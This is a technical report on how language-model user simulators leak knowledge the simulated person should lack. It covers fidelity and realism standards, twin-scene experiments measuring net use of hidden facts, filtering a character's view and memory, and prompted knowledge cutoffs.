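# Simulating a user who does not know something

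## What a simulated user is, and what not knowing requires of it

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of an interaction with a computer system. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2023) defines its job as producing every action a given user might take while trying to complete a given task with a given system. In Balog and Zhai's notation, the simulator is a function from a state to an action, and the state consists of the task, the system, the user and the interaction history. The description of the user covers traits such as age, preferences and technical skill. It also has to cover what the user does not know, which is hard to build into current simulators.

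Simulating a user who does not know something was easy with the early, rule-based simulators that *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes. A programmer gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda of pending actions, which determined its next move, and the user had no knowledge beyond what the programmer put in. Most recent simulators are large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They can hold an open-ended conversation, which the rule-based programs could not, but they also bring in knowledge from their training. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) lists broad world knowledge among the foundations of these simulators, and the difficulty of strictly controlling their cognitive limits among the weaknesses. This difficulty is largely a result of that broad knowledge.

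Here, a language model "knows" a fact only in the sense that the fact is in its prompt (the text it receives before it replies) or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can shape what it writes. Simulated ignorance means that the model knows a fact in this sense but behaves as if it didn't. True ignorance means that the model never received the fact, in training or in the prompt.

### What simulated users are for

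Simulated users are most commonly used for testing. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated customer who receives written instructions with objectives, and an assistant that has to consult databases, follow company policy and get the rest of what it needs from the customer. The assistant passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the assistant's replies contained the information the task required. Much of the appeal of simulated users is their lower cost. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent around $10,000 collecting 909 conversations between people and assistants for *SimulatorArena*, and put the cost of their simulated users at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

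Developers also train assistants against simulated users. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) distinguishes generating conversations for later use as training data from reinforcement learning, in which the assistant improves by trial and error while it talks to the simulator. In *MIMESIS* (2026), assistants trained with a purpose-built simulator did better than those trained with the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 as the simulator, under all nine simulated users that the researchers had kept out of training.

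Market researchers and social scientists have models fill in questionnaires. One model plays a thousand respondents, including, in an example from *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one who has never heard of the product and another who uses it every day. Teachers can also practise on simulated pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that trainee teachers get few hours in real classrooms and meet only the pupils who happen to be there, whereas a simulated pupil can be confused or disengaged on demand, at no risk to a child.

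A pupil who already understands fractions gives a trainee nothing to practise on. The other uses also depend on the user not knowing something, though less obviously. Dou and colleagues treat the gap between what the user knows and what the assistant knows as essential to a meaningful interaction, because without it the assistant could finish the task without talking to the user. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, give the example of a doctor and a patient who ask an assistant the same question about the signs that a lymphoma has changed type. A dense answer about symptoms and imaging protocols serves the doctor well, but the patient lacks the concepts it assumes and may take in very little of it. This failure would not show up in a simulation where the patient had a doctor's knowledge.

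### A customer who does not know two things

Suppose a woman writes to her phone company's support chat, over her home Wi-Fi, because mobile data has stopped working on her phone. She does not know that the company has suspended her account after a card payment failed. She has also never heard of an access point name, the setting that tells a phone which gateway in the operator's network leads to the internet. The scenario borrows from the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant guides a simulated customer through repairs to a simulated phone, but the woman and the two gaps in her knowledge are invented.

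Suppose the assistant under test is mediocre. Without looking at her account, it tells her to check her access point name. The real woman would answer something like "my what?", and the assistant would have to explain what the setting does and where to find it. A simulator that draws on a language model's knowledge of phones opens the right menu and reads back the value, so the assistant never has to explain. Next, the assistant advises her to reset the phone to its factory settings. The real woman might well do it, lose an evening, and still have no mobile data. A simulator whose prompt mentions the suspension may decline the advice or ask whether there is a problem with her bill, which gives away the diagnosis and leads the test to record a success that the assistant did not earn.

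*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test in which the assistant must find out a user's preferences over a long period, gives the simulated user no access to those preferences, on the grounds that a leak would make the tasks much easier and undermine the evaluation. There is also evidence that simulated users are too easy for assistants to deal with in general. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty, and the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people.

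Excess knowledge is only one possible explanation of that result. A simulator that is merely very cooperative would produce much the same pattern. Lee, Lee and colleagues suggest that if hidden database entries or correct solutions reached the simulated customer's replies, they could make her unnaturally helpful and raise the assistant's score. This is a conjecture, because their experiment measured questionnaire ratings and did not involve an assistant.

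### Where the unwanted knowledge sits

The simulator can get the fact of the suspension only from the prompt, because no training data mentions this woman's account. The fact easily ends up there, since whoever writes the test needs a full description of the scenario, including what is wrong and how to fix it, and the quickest way to brief the simulator is to paste in the whole description. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar practice in games, where the software keeps one record of the world, including who is present and who can hear whom, and passes it to a model that speaks as one character at a time.

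The access point name is an example of parametric knowledge, which a model stores in its weights during training. Nobody chose to give the simulator this knowledge, and deleting text from the prompt can't remove it because it was never there. The model has also learned many related facts, such as how operators configure phones and what usually causes a phone to lose its data connection.

A model that knows how phone companies operate may guess at a suspension from hints in the conversation, as a person might, for instance when the customer mentions that her bank has just sent her a new card. Such a guess draws on general knowledge, not the company's database. Whether it counts against the simulator depends on how often a customer who didn't know about the suspension would make the same guess.

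### Four ways of taking a fact away

The easiest approach is to tell the model that it does not know something. However, the sentence "you do not know that your account is suspended" informs the model of the suspension. Zhang found that hidden facts in the prompt appear in many models' replies even when those models correctly state what the character can perceive. For the access point name, the prompt can either name the term, which has the same drawback, or describe the sort of person the user is. Barres and colleagues use a persona with low technical knowledge, and the model must then infer which words such a person would not recognise.

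*KnowSim* specifies what the user knows in more detail. Its simulator uses a graph of the concepts relevant to a question and labels each one as unaware, struggling, partial understanding, or knows well. The simulated user must not bring up a concept she is unaware of, and must make plausible errors on one she is struggling with. For the phone customer, a builder could label "mobile data" as partial understanding and "access point name" as unaware. The model playing her still understands every concept in the graph, so it is still simulating ignorance, though with better instructions.

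Context withholding means leaving out of the simulator's prompt whatever the simulated person does not know. In τ²-bench, the company's records and the customer's phone are separate databases, each with its own tools. The assistant can look up a customer, while the simulated customer can check her status bar or switch off airplane mode. This arrangement keeps the suspension on the company's side, so the simulator has no knowledge of it to suppress. Withholding achieves almost nothing for the access point name, because even if the prompt avoids the term, the simulator can use everything it learned about it in training as soon as the assistant mentions it.

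To remove that knowledge, a builder has to change the model. Knowledge editing changes the weights to replace a chosen fact with another statement. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Neither applies to the suspension, which was never in the weights. Editing the fact about the access point name might leave the model with the statement that it is the name of one's home Wi-Fi network. This would give the customer a believable false belief, whereas unlearning aims to leave a gap in her knowledge. Either method has to change the fact in every form that might come up in conversation, without damaging what she does know about her phone.

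The last treatment is to train a model on data that leave the knowledge out. Again the suspension needs no treatment, since a customer invented after training isn't in the training data. To make a model truly ignorant of access point names, someone would have to remove every manual, forum thread and help page that explains them, as well as any passages from which the model could work out the explanation, and then pay for a training run. The woman is also ignorant of many other things, and the next simulated customer will be ignorant of different ones.

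### Fidelity to the specification

The first standard this report uses to judge a simulator is fidelity to the specification, meaning that the simulator's behaviour agrees with the written description of what the person knows. More precisely, when the person does not know a fact, the simulator's replies should have the same distribution as those of a model that never learned it.

Write M for the model, h for the conversation so far, d for a description of the customer that leaves the fact out, f for the fact, n for the instruction that she does not know it, and r for a possible reply. For the suspension, which sits in the prompt, the two quantities to compare are

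P(r | h, d, f, n; M) and P(r | h, d; M).

The left-hand probability is that of the reply when the prompt contains the fact f and an instruction to ignore it, and the right-hand probability is that of the same reply when the prompt contains neither. If the two are equal for every reply and every conversation, the simulated ignorance is perfect by this standard. Any difference due to f is knowledge leakage, which means that knowledge the simulated person could not have affected the simulated reply.

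Comparing probabilities matters because one reply rarely shows whether the fact has leaked. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the simulated customer asks whether there might be a problem with her account in 5 conversations out of 100 when the model lacks the fact, and in 40 when it has the fact. The extra 35 are leakage, although none of the 40 looks suspicious on its own. A simulator that never asks also fails, because it avoids the subject more carefully than an ignorant customer would, and only a model that has the fact could do that. Leaks also build on one another, since h contains the simulator's own earlier messages. An experimenter can hold the conversation fixed and compare the next reply, or let both versions run to the end and compare whole conversations, which usually shows larger differences.

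The standard also applies to what the customer does know. She can see her status bar, and she remembers that everything worked on Tuesday. A simulator that becomes vague about all of this avoids the leak but is useless as a customer. Permitted use, meaning how often a simulator uses information the simulated person has, should therefore stay high while leakage falls.

When a fact is in the prompt, the right-hand side is easy to compute by deleting the line that states the fact and running the same model again. This comparison model is itself a better simulator than the one under test, so a builder who can construct it might as well use it. This is why withholding is the natural remedy for prompt knowledge. It is still difficult to decide which traces of the fact to leave in. For example, if two people nearby speak Spanish, a character who doesn't know Spanish should still notice that they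 spoke.

For the access point name the comparison becomes

P(r | h, d, n; M) and P(r | h, d; M₋f),

where M₋f is a model that went through the same training as M, except that the fact was missing from it. Deleting a line no longer helps, because the fact is in M itself. In most cases M₋f does not exist, and making it would take the filtered training run described above. It is not even clear what M₋f should be, since one has to decide how much related knowledge goes out with the fact. Yuan and colleagues hold that language models cannot genuinely "unknow" a solution method once training has instilled it, so that an expert's habits continue to shape the answers of a simulated novice.

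Researchers therefore look for substitutes. One is a twin, a matched copy of a test item in which only the fact at issue is changed or invented. For the phone customer, the assistant could ask about a "carrier bridge label", a setting that does not exist. If the simulator shows much less confusion about the real term than about the made-up one, its knowledge of the real term is a likely cause. This inference depends on how well the two terms are matched, because "access point name" might sound more familiar than the made-up term even to someone who has never seen either.

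### Realism

A simulator can meet the first standard and still behave unlike a real confused customer. Realism is how closely the simulator's behaviour matches that of real people who lack the knowledge. In the same notation, the right-hand side becomes the probability of the reply r, given the conversation h, among real people who fit the description d and do not know f. Because this probability describes people, experiments on models alone cannot supply it.

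People who lack a fact usually believe something else in its place. The phone customer may believe that she has used up her monthly data, or that her new phone case blocks the signal, and she will defend that belief when the assistant contradicts it. Yuan and colleagues require simulated pupils to show a misconception consistently on every problem it bears on, while staying competent elsewhere. The customer also lacks the words to describe her problem precisely. She may write that "the internet is gone", which could mean the mobile network, the Wi-Fi or one broken app. *KnowSim* tries to capture this by letting the simulated user ask explicit, vague or deferential questions, depending on how well she understands concepts related to the one at issue. Finally, the customer does not know that there is a setting to ask about. A simulated user who says "I'm not familiar with access point names,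 could you explain?" has identified her own gap in correct terminology, as a well-informed person pretending to be ignorant would.

A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. One trained on no text about access point names would be faithful to the specification, but it might still be unlike her, describing her problem in neat paragraphs and listing the steps she has already tried, because it learned how to write a good support request from other material. Conversely, a model with full knowledge might learn from examples to imitate confused customers so closely that nobody could tell its messages from theirs, and still steer the conversation towards the unpaid bill a little more often than they do.

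Each standard also needs something that builders often lack. Fidelity needs a specification precise enough to show when the simulator has violated it, and "a user with low technical knowledge" leaves open whether the user has heard of roaming. Yuan and colleagues want every simulated pupil to come with a declaration of what it can draw on, where its errors come from and whether its state changes during the lesson. Realism needs a comparison group of people whose ignorance has been checked, which most simulators don't have. *KnowSim* gave its participants a ten-question test before any conversation and sorted them into novices, intermediates and advanced users.

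## Facts in the prompt that the simulated person could not perceive

People also find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what a less informed person believes, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, told adults about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki doesn't know the violin has been moved, so its real location should not affect the answer. Participants who knew it was in the red container gave an average probability of 34% that she would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it was no longer in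 the blue one.

The effect is probably real but smaller than first reported. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven times with larger samples and estimated the difference at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In their largest run, with about 300 people in each group, the two averages were 22% and 17%.

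The design compares the same judgement made with and without the fact, as the fidelity standard does for a simulator. Language models playing a character fail a similar test much more visibly.

### Twin scenes and net use

Zhang ran the test on 480 short scenes. In each one, the prompt contains a fact and information implying that the character could not perceive it, and a companion then questions the character. In one scene, Alex, a colleague of the volunteer Mira Sen, says that the glove is in the church. The record of the scene includes his sentence but flags it as inaudible to Mira. When the companion asked her what information she got about the item and its location, Qwen3.5-9B, speaking as Mira, replied "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" and added that he hadn't been speaking to her directly.

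A single reply of this kind could be a lucky guess, at least when the place is an obvious one. Zhang therefore gave every scene a twin in which only the hidden fact differs. In Mira's twin scene, the broom is in the stairwell. A scoring program checks whether each reply names the object or place from its own version (the target) or from the other version (the foil), and the score for a reply is

D = I(target) − I(foil),

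where I is 1 if the reply names the thing and 0 if it doesn't. The average of D is the net use. Call the versions A and B, and write p(a | B) for the share of replies to version B that name version A's fact, and so on. Then

net use = ½ [p(a | A) − p(b | A) + p(b | B) − p(a | B)],

which can be regrouped as

net use = ½ [(p(a | A) − p(a | B)) + (p(b | B) − p(b | A))].

The first inner bracket is the increase in mentions of A's fact when the prompt contains that fact instead of B's. The second is the corresponding increase for B's fact. If a model ignores the hidden fact, its replies to the two versions have the same distribution, so both brackets are zero.

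Suppose a model has Mira suggest the church in 30% of her replies, whatever the record contains. Those replies add 30 points in version A, where the church is the target, and subtract 30 in version B, where it is the foil, so the guesses cancel. Looking only at version A, one would have counted a leak in 30% of replies. In the real scene, Qwen3.5-9B named the glove and the church in one version and the broom and the stairwell in the other, which gives the maximum net use of 100 percentage points.

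Net use measures only mentions of the fact. A character who turns evasive in both versions, or who hints that Alex said something useful, scores zero, so a net use of zero doesn't establish that the distributions are equal, as the fidelity standard requires. The scoring seems sound. Two annotators labelled 790 replies without seeing which model or condition they came from, and their labels matched the program's on whether the reply used the target in 773 of the 782 cases they could resolve.

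Zhang measures permitted use by making the same fact accessible (for instance, setting Mira's flag to audible) and counting the replies that use it.

### Speech that the character did not hear or understand

Zhang's first study covers 11 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), none with more than 40 billion parameters. The models play characters from a role-playing game who are present when someone speaks. In some scenes the speech is in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and the scene record lists only other languages for the character. In the rest it is in English, and a flag marks it as inaudible.

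Net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. Every model scored at least 45 points on both. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies matched the target, so the models were taking the fact from the hidden sentence. Under a stricter rule that counted only replies naming both the object and the place, net use was still 48 and 55 points. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

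Misreading the scene explains little of this. In a separate call, Zhang showed each model the same record and asked it, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, and net use was 68.4 points in the scenes where the answer was correct. Misreading matters more for a few models. GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the foreign speech in every scene, and Phi-4 recognised inaudible speech as inaudible in only 34% of scenes. Some replies contain both the correct reading and the leak. In one, the character says "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying" and then mentions the parking lot.

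The name "curse of knowledge" therefore fits these models only loosely. Birch and Bloom's participants gave a biased estimate of what Vicki would do, whereas most of these models correctly judge what the character can perceive and then write a reply that disregards it. The effect sizes can't be compared either, because Birch and Bloom measured shifts in an estimated probability, while the experiment on models counted replies. Research on children offers a closer parallel. Psychologists test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief, and Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, discuss how the child's own knowledge of the truth affects these tests. According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, young children pass as often as older ones when the task does not require them to overcome that knowledge. A child who understands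 false beliefs may therefore fail the usual task because knowing the truth interferes with their answer.

Quizzing the model about what the user knows is therefore a poor check on the simulation. A model may correctly answer that the phone customer doesn't know her account is suspended, and still have her ask about her bill.

The wording of the boundary matters a good deal, but it doesn't solve the problem for most models. The 66.7-point figure comes from records that only list the languages a character speaks. Net use falls by 21.6 points when a flag marks the speech as not understood, and by 32.7 when a plain English sentence says the character can't speak the language. Even with that sentence, six of the 11 models stay between 39 and 69 points. For inaudible English speech, net use falls by 25.8 points when the inaudibility is described in the scene instead of only flagged. These differences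 are larger than the gap between the two headline figures, 66.7 and 72.2, so we can't tell from those figures whether hearing or language is the harder boundary. When Zhang marked both with the same kind of flag, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than speech in a language the character didn't know.

Larger models are not reliably better. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use under the language list rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. Part of this rise may reflect ability, since a very small model can fail to extract the fact.

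### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

The second study uses a simpler format, the one in Mira's scene. It adds two cases in which the character lacks information, an action out of their sight and a message addressed to someone else. Zhang did not tune anything to the final 96 scenes and invented new characters for them, so no model could have learned about those characters in training. Across the 11 models, net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 35.6 for speech in an unknown language, 60.6 for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages.

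Private messages are the most similar of these to the suspended phone account, because in both cases other parties hold information that the simulated person never received. For the other three kinds of event, flagging the event itself produced 18 to 33 points less leakage than listing who perceived it, but for private messages the difference was only 3.4 points. Adding a written rule to the flag helped by 38 points for private messages but changed net use for foreign speech by only 4 points.

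In four models that Zhang tested further, the leak persisted after four rounds of unrelated conversation. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points, with the original event still in the prompt. The hidden fact also affected what characters did. When they had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact so that it pointed to a given place raised the share of characters who went there by 49 to 63 points. A filter that scans a character's words for forbidden facts would miss this effect on actions. It would also miss a simulated customer who never mentions the suspension but declines to reset her phone.

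### Models that comply, and prompts that stop them complying

Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested did much better. The tests used the central conditions of the first study, with the companion asking what the speakers had said. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point of net use, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 9. Their permitted use was about 99%, so they were not just refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse, with 26 points when the record listed the character's languages and 36 with a flag. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 and 78 points on the two headline conditions, so size alone doesn't explain the good results.

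These results show that a model can learn to respect such a boundary. They are weaker evidence that a given model will do so in someone else's simulation, because compliance in several models depended on the format of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first study and at no more than 4 in the second. To find out why, Zhang started from the second study's prompts and swapped in features of the first study one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's leakage from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. The layout affected Qwen3.8-27B much less, but a different description of the character raised its leakage from 9 to 68. In two other models, the wording of the companion's question raised leakage.

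Zhang also swapped in the general instructions, character description, layout and question all at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Across all the swaps, the open-weight models still used audible speech in at least 80% of replies on average, so the swaps had not generally made characters more or less talkative. Reorganising a scenario file or rewriting a persona in a livelier style could therefore make a simulator that passed its checks start leaking facts the character could not perceive. The proprietary results also come from single runs with one type of question, so other formats might still cause leaks in the four models that stayed at or below 1.

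Zhang suggests that the leak comes from the models' training text. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things a character failed to notice, so a model that continues a scene from complete information is following a familiar pattern. If so, asking the model to write the character's line as the scene's author should leak about as much as asking it to be the character. The third study found this, with net use of 76 and 81 points for authors and 82 and 87 for role-play. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Zhang examined only what the models wrote, not how they produced it.

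Letting a model reason at length before it replies has mixed effects. Across seven open-weight models, reasoning did not change average net use of foreign speech the character could not understand. Average net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18, while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character doesn't understand, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, which fell from 26 points to 3 at a higher setting, with permitted use unchanged at 100%.

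### Giving the model only the character's view

Context withholding avoids all of this. Zhang's version, the character view, works as follows:

1. The software that runs the simulation keeps a record, outside the model, of every event and of who could perceive it.
2. Before the model speaks as a character, the software copies into the prompt each event that the character could perceive.
3. It replaces every other event with whatever the character could still observe. For speech in Japanese, this is that Alex said something in Japanese. For a hidden action, it is that Alex appears to put something away, and for a private message, that Alex sent a message. Speech out of earshot leaves nothing.
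4. The model gets this view in place of the full record.

Across the 11 open-weight models, the view lowered net use from an average of 60.7 points to zero and changed permitted use by less than 1 point. In the search task, the hidden fact no longer affected where characters looked. When given the view, Mira replied that she hadn't received the latest findings yet. When the flag made Alex's sentence audible, she passed it on correctly.

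Step 3 distinguishes the view from deleting events. Deletion also brings net use to zero, but it makes the character ignorant of too much. In four models, characters acknowledged the observable part of an event in 32% of replies after deletion, 73% with the full record, and 100% with the view. The phone customer could not perceive the company suspending her account, but she could observe that her mobile data stopped working on Wednesday. Deleting the whole event would leave her with no reason to contact support.

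The alternatives to an external filter have the model do the filtering. Zhang compared several methods on six open-weight models and 48 scenes. Each table cell gives net use in percentage points, then permitted use as a percentage.

| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record with flag | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
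| Full record with flag and written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Self-filtering | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
| Deleting the event | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
| Character view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

In self-filtering, the model first reduces the scene to what the character can access, then answers from the result. This nearly stops the leak for foreign speech and private messages, but it also removes much of what the character should know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who speaks Japanese, and how often it used such sentences when the character could understand them fell from 86% to zero. Self-filtering barely helps with unheard speech.

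A milder variant, the list-first prompt, asks the model to list what the character can perceive and understand, then reply from that list. In Zhang's first study, it cut net use by 65% on average and lowered permitted use by 2 points on speech that a translator had made accessible. Results varied by model. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, kept the hidden facts out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden facts into 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Zhang recommends the method only when nobody has recorded who can perceive what, and only if the list is checked. This check is practical because a program can search a short list for a known fact more easily than it can judge a free reply.

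Withholding facts can also make the simulated conversation go less well. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) compared social simulations written from an all-knowing perspective with simulations in which the participants held different information. Models did better in the all-knowing simulations, which the researchers consider unrealistic, and struggled in the others. A builder who moves to a filtered prompt may therefore see more misunderstandings and failed tasks, which can be a sign that the earlier scores were too high.

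### Filtering what a character remembers

Each of Zhang's scenes contains one event, but a novel contains thousands, and a long customer history may too. Systems for long role-plays therefore store the material in a memory and retrieve a few relevant items for each reply, so the filter has to work on the memory.

The simplest rule is to go by whether the character was present. *MemRole* (2026) builds a character's memory only from earlier scenes in which the character is physically present, and stores them as summaries from the character's perspective. Zhang describes MENTOR, a system that keeps a separate memory for each role so that information does not pass between roles. Presence is only a rough guide to knowledge, though, because a character can be in the room and not understand the Spanish, or can learn from a newspaper about an event miles away. If a language model writes the summaries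 from the full scene, they may also include facts the character could not perceive, because the model has the same task as in the list-first prompt, where several models failed to leave out hidden facts.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, use a finer rule in their system ReverieMem. It stores each fact from a novel together with the set of characters who could know it. If V(f) is that set for a fact f, and F is the set of all stored facts, then a character c can retrieve only from

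F_c = { f in F : c is in V(f) }.

A character is in V(f) if they took part in the event, observed it, or belong to an organisation where the information is public, or if the fact is common knowledge in the world of the story. For example, the members of the Reform Club in *Around the World in Eighty Days* can all know about the photograph of Phileas Fogg that hangs there, whether or not they appear in the scene that mentions it. A language model proposes these assignments and the researchers check them against the text. For each character, ReverieMem also keeps first-person summaries of the scenes where that character was present.

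Tang and colleagues tested the system on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. In 2,442 of them the character could know the answer. In the other 1,944 the correct choice is a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." One question asks Dr Seward, in *Dracula*, whom Lucy imitated in private. She wrote about it only in her diary, so he should decline. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of question,

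KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂),

where a₁ is the accuracy on the n₁ answerable questions and a₂ the accuracy on the n₂ questions to decline. The harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low, so a character who always declines gets nothing. The two accuracies play roughly the parts that permitted use and low leakage play in Zhang's experiments.

With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, ReverieMem answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 81% of the unanswerable ones, for a score of 73. A basic retrieval system that searched the whole book answered 64% correctly and declined 10%, for a score of 19. The best of the six comparison systems scored 39. Switching off ReverieMem's visibility rule while keeping the stored facts the same lowered correct refusals from 81% to 50%. It also lowered correct answers from 68% to 55%, perhaps because facts from elsewhere in the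 book crowd out the character's own. When the researchers assigned the visibility labels at random, the score dropped to 42.

The margin over the other systems probably overstates ReverieMem's advantage somewhat. ReverieMem uses visibility judgements to decide which facts a character may retrieve, and the test uses the same kind of judgement to decide which questions the character should decline. None of the other systems had these judgements, and independent annotators have not yet checked them. The test also has no twins, so it can't separate leaks from guesses. For example, when asked about Lucy's imitation, another system's Dr Seward named Mr Swales, but the correct answer was Mina Harker. The test counts this as a failure to decline, even though no hidden fact had reached the reply.

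### Access records and prior knowledge

All of these filters require someone to know what the simulated person could perceive. Zhang assumes the access data is correct, and can do so because template-generated scenes with a single hidden fact contain little ambiguity. Scenes with many characters, or with facts that follow from one another, remain untested. Access can be harder to determine in a customer-service scenario. Suppose the phone company emailed a customer when her card payment failed. Whether she knows depends on whether she opened the email, which the company's database may not record. Someone has to decide whether she knows, and that decision determines what the simulator treats as unknown. Tang and colleagues discarded test questions where a character's access was ambiguous, but a builder who needs to simulate a whole customer can't do that.

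Filtering the prompt also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes deduces a messenger's background while Inspector Lestrade is elsewhere. Tang and colleagues point out that a model playing Lestrade may confirm the deduction either because the fact came up in a shared memory or because the model learned it in training. Filtering the prompt can prevent only the first. Their results hint at how much the second matters. Given a character profile and no text from the novel, GPT-5-mini chose the right answer to 36% of the answerable questions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice among five options. It also failed to decline 62% of the questions that were beyond the character's knowledge. Some of this is guesswork and some may come from the profile, but the novels include *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, which were very likely in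 the model's training data.

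## Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date

Filtering the prompt cannot remove knowledge stored in a model's weights, so the easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore it. The most common such instruction in the experiments is the prompted cutoff, which tells the model to answer as if it knew nothing about events after a chosen date.

Most researchers who study prompted cutoffs are interested in forecasting, not simulated users. They want to know how well a model predicts events, and waiting for new events can take years. Asking about past events is quicker, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training, so the researchers tell it to disregard that knowledge. A model gets the same sort of instruction when it simulates a customer who must not know what an access point name is.

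Dates make a good test because they set a sharp boundary, and anyone can look up whether an event happened before or after March 2020. There are thousands of events to choose from, and an experimenter can first check that the model knows about each one by asking without imposing the earlier date. Every model also has a real knowledge cutoff, and questions about later events show how it behaves when it doesn't know the outcome. These questions partly make up for not having M₋f, the model that never learned the fact, but using them means comparing answers to different questions.

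### Characters who must not know the rest of their story

An early version of this test came from role-play. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character fixed at a point in the story. Harry Potter in his fifth year at school, for example, should not mention that he later marries Ginny Weasley. The prompt forbade the model to mention anything later than the character's point in the story, but only 46% of GPT-4o's replies to questions about future events were consistent with what the character could know.

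Withholding later passages from GPT-4 Turbo helped very little, presumably because the later chapters were already in its weights. When it could look up only passages from before the character's point in the novels, its score on future events rose from 46.5% to 50%.

A separate dating step worked much better. The model first identified the book and chapter the question referred to, and if these came later than the character's point in the story, the prompt then included a hint not to answer. This raised GPT-4o's score to 94.5%, although its score on past events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. The step relies on the question referring to the future event, so it misses events that affect the answer but don't appear in the question.

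### Three kinds of question about the past

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested direct and indirect questions separately, with three sets of items:

- The factual set has 675 yes-or-no questions whose answer changed at a known time. "Is TikTok accessible in India?" should get a yes if the pretend date is before the ban of 2020.
- The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a pretend date around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
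- The counterfactual set has 689 questions whose answer depends on a later event that the question does not mention.

For the factual and counterfactual sets, a model succeeds on an item if the cutoff instruction changes its answer. Across three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o) and two versions of the instruction, success averaged about 82.5% on the factual set, 70.0% on the semantic set and 19.2% on the counterfactual set.

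One counterfactual item sets the date at 2018 and asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics. Someone in 2018 would have said 2020, the scheduled year. The pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, so a model that answers 2021 has used information from after 2018. The question doesn't mention the pandemic or the postponement, so to answer 2020 the model has to connect 2021 with the postponement, place the postponement after 2018, and go back to the original schedule. A direct question about COVID-19 would be much easier, because it names the event that the model should treat as unknown.

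A simulated phone customer could fail in the same way. She might follow her instructions and say "my what?" when the assistant mentions access point names, but still describe her symptoms in just the way that would lead a technician to that setting.

Even the good result on the factual set is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. A historian who remembers when India banned TikTok can say whether it was accessible there in 2019 without forgetting the ban. A model that answers this way follows the instruction by using the later fact.

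The measure for the semantic set is also lenient. Gao and colleagues convert each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute

s = cos(definition, old meaning) / [cos(definition, old meaning) + cos(definition, new meaning)],

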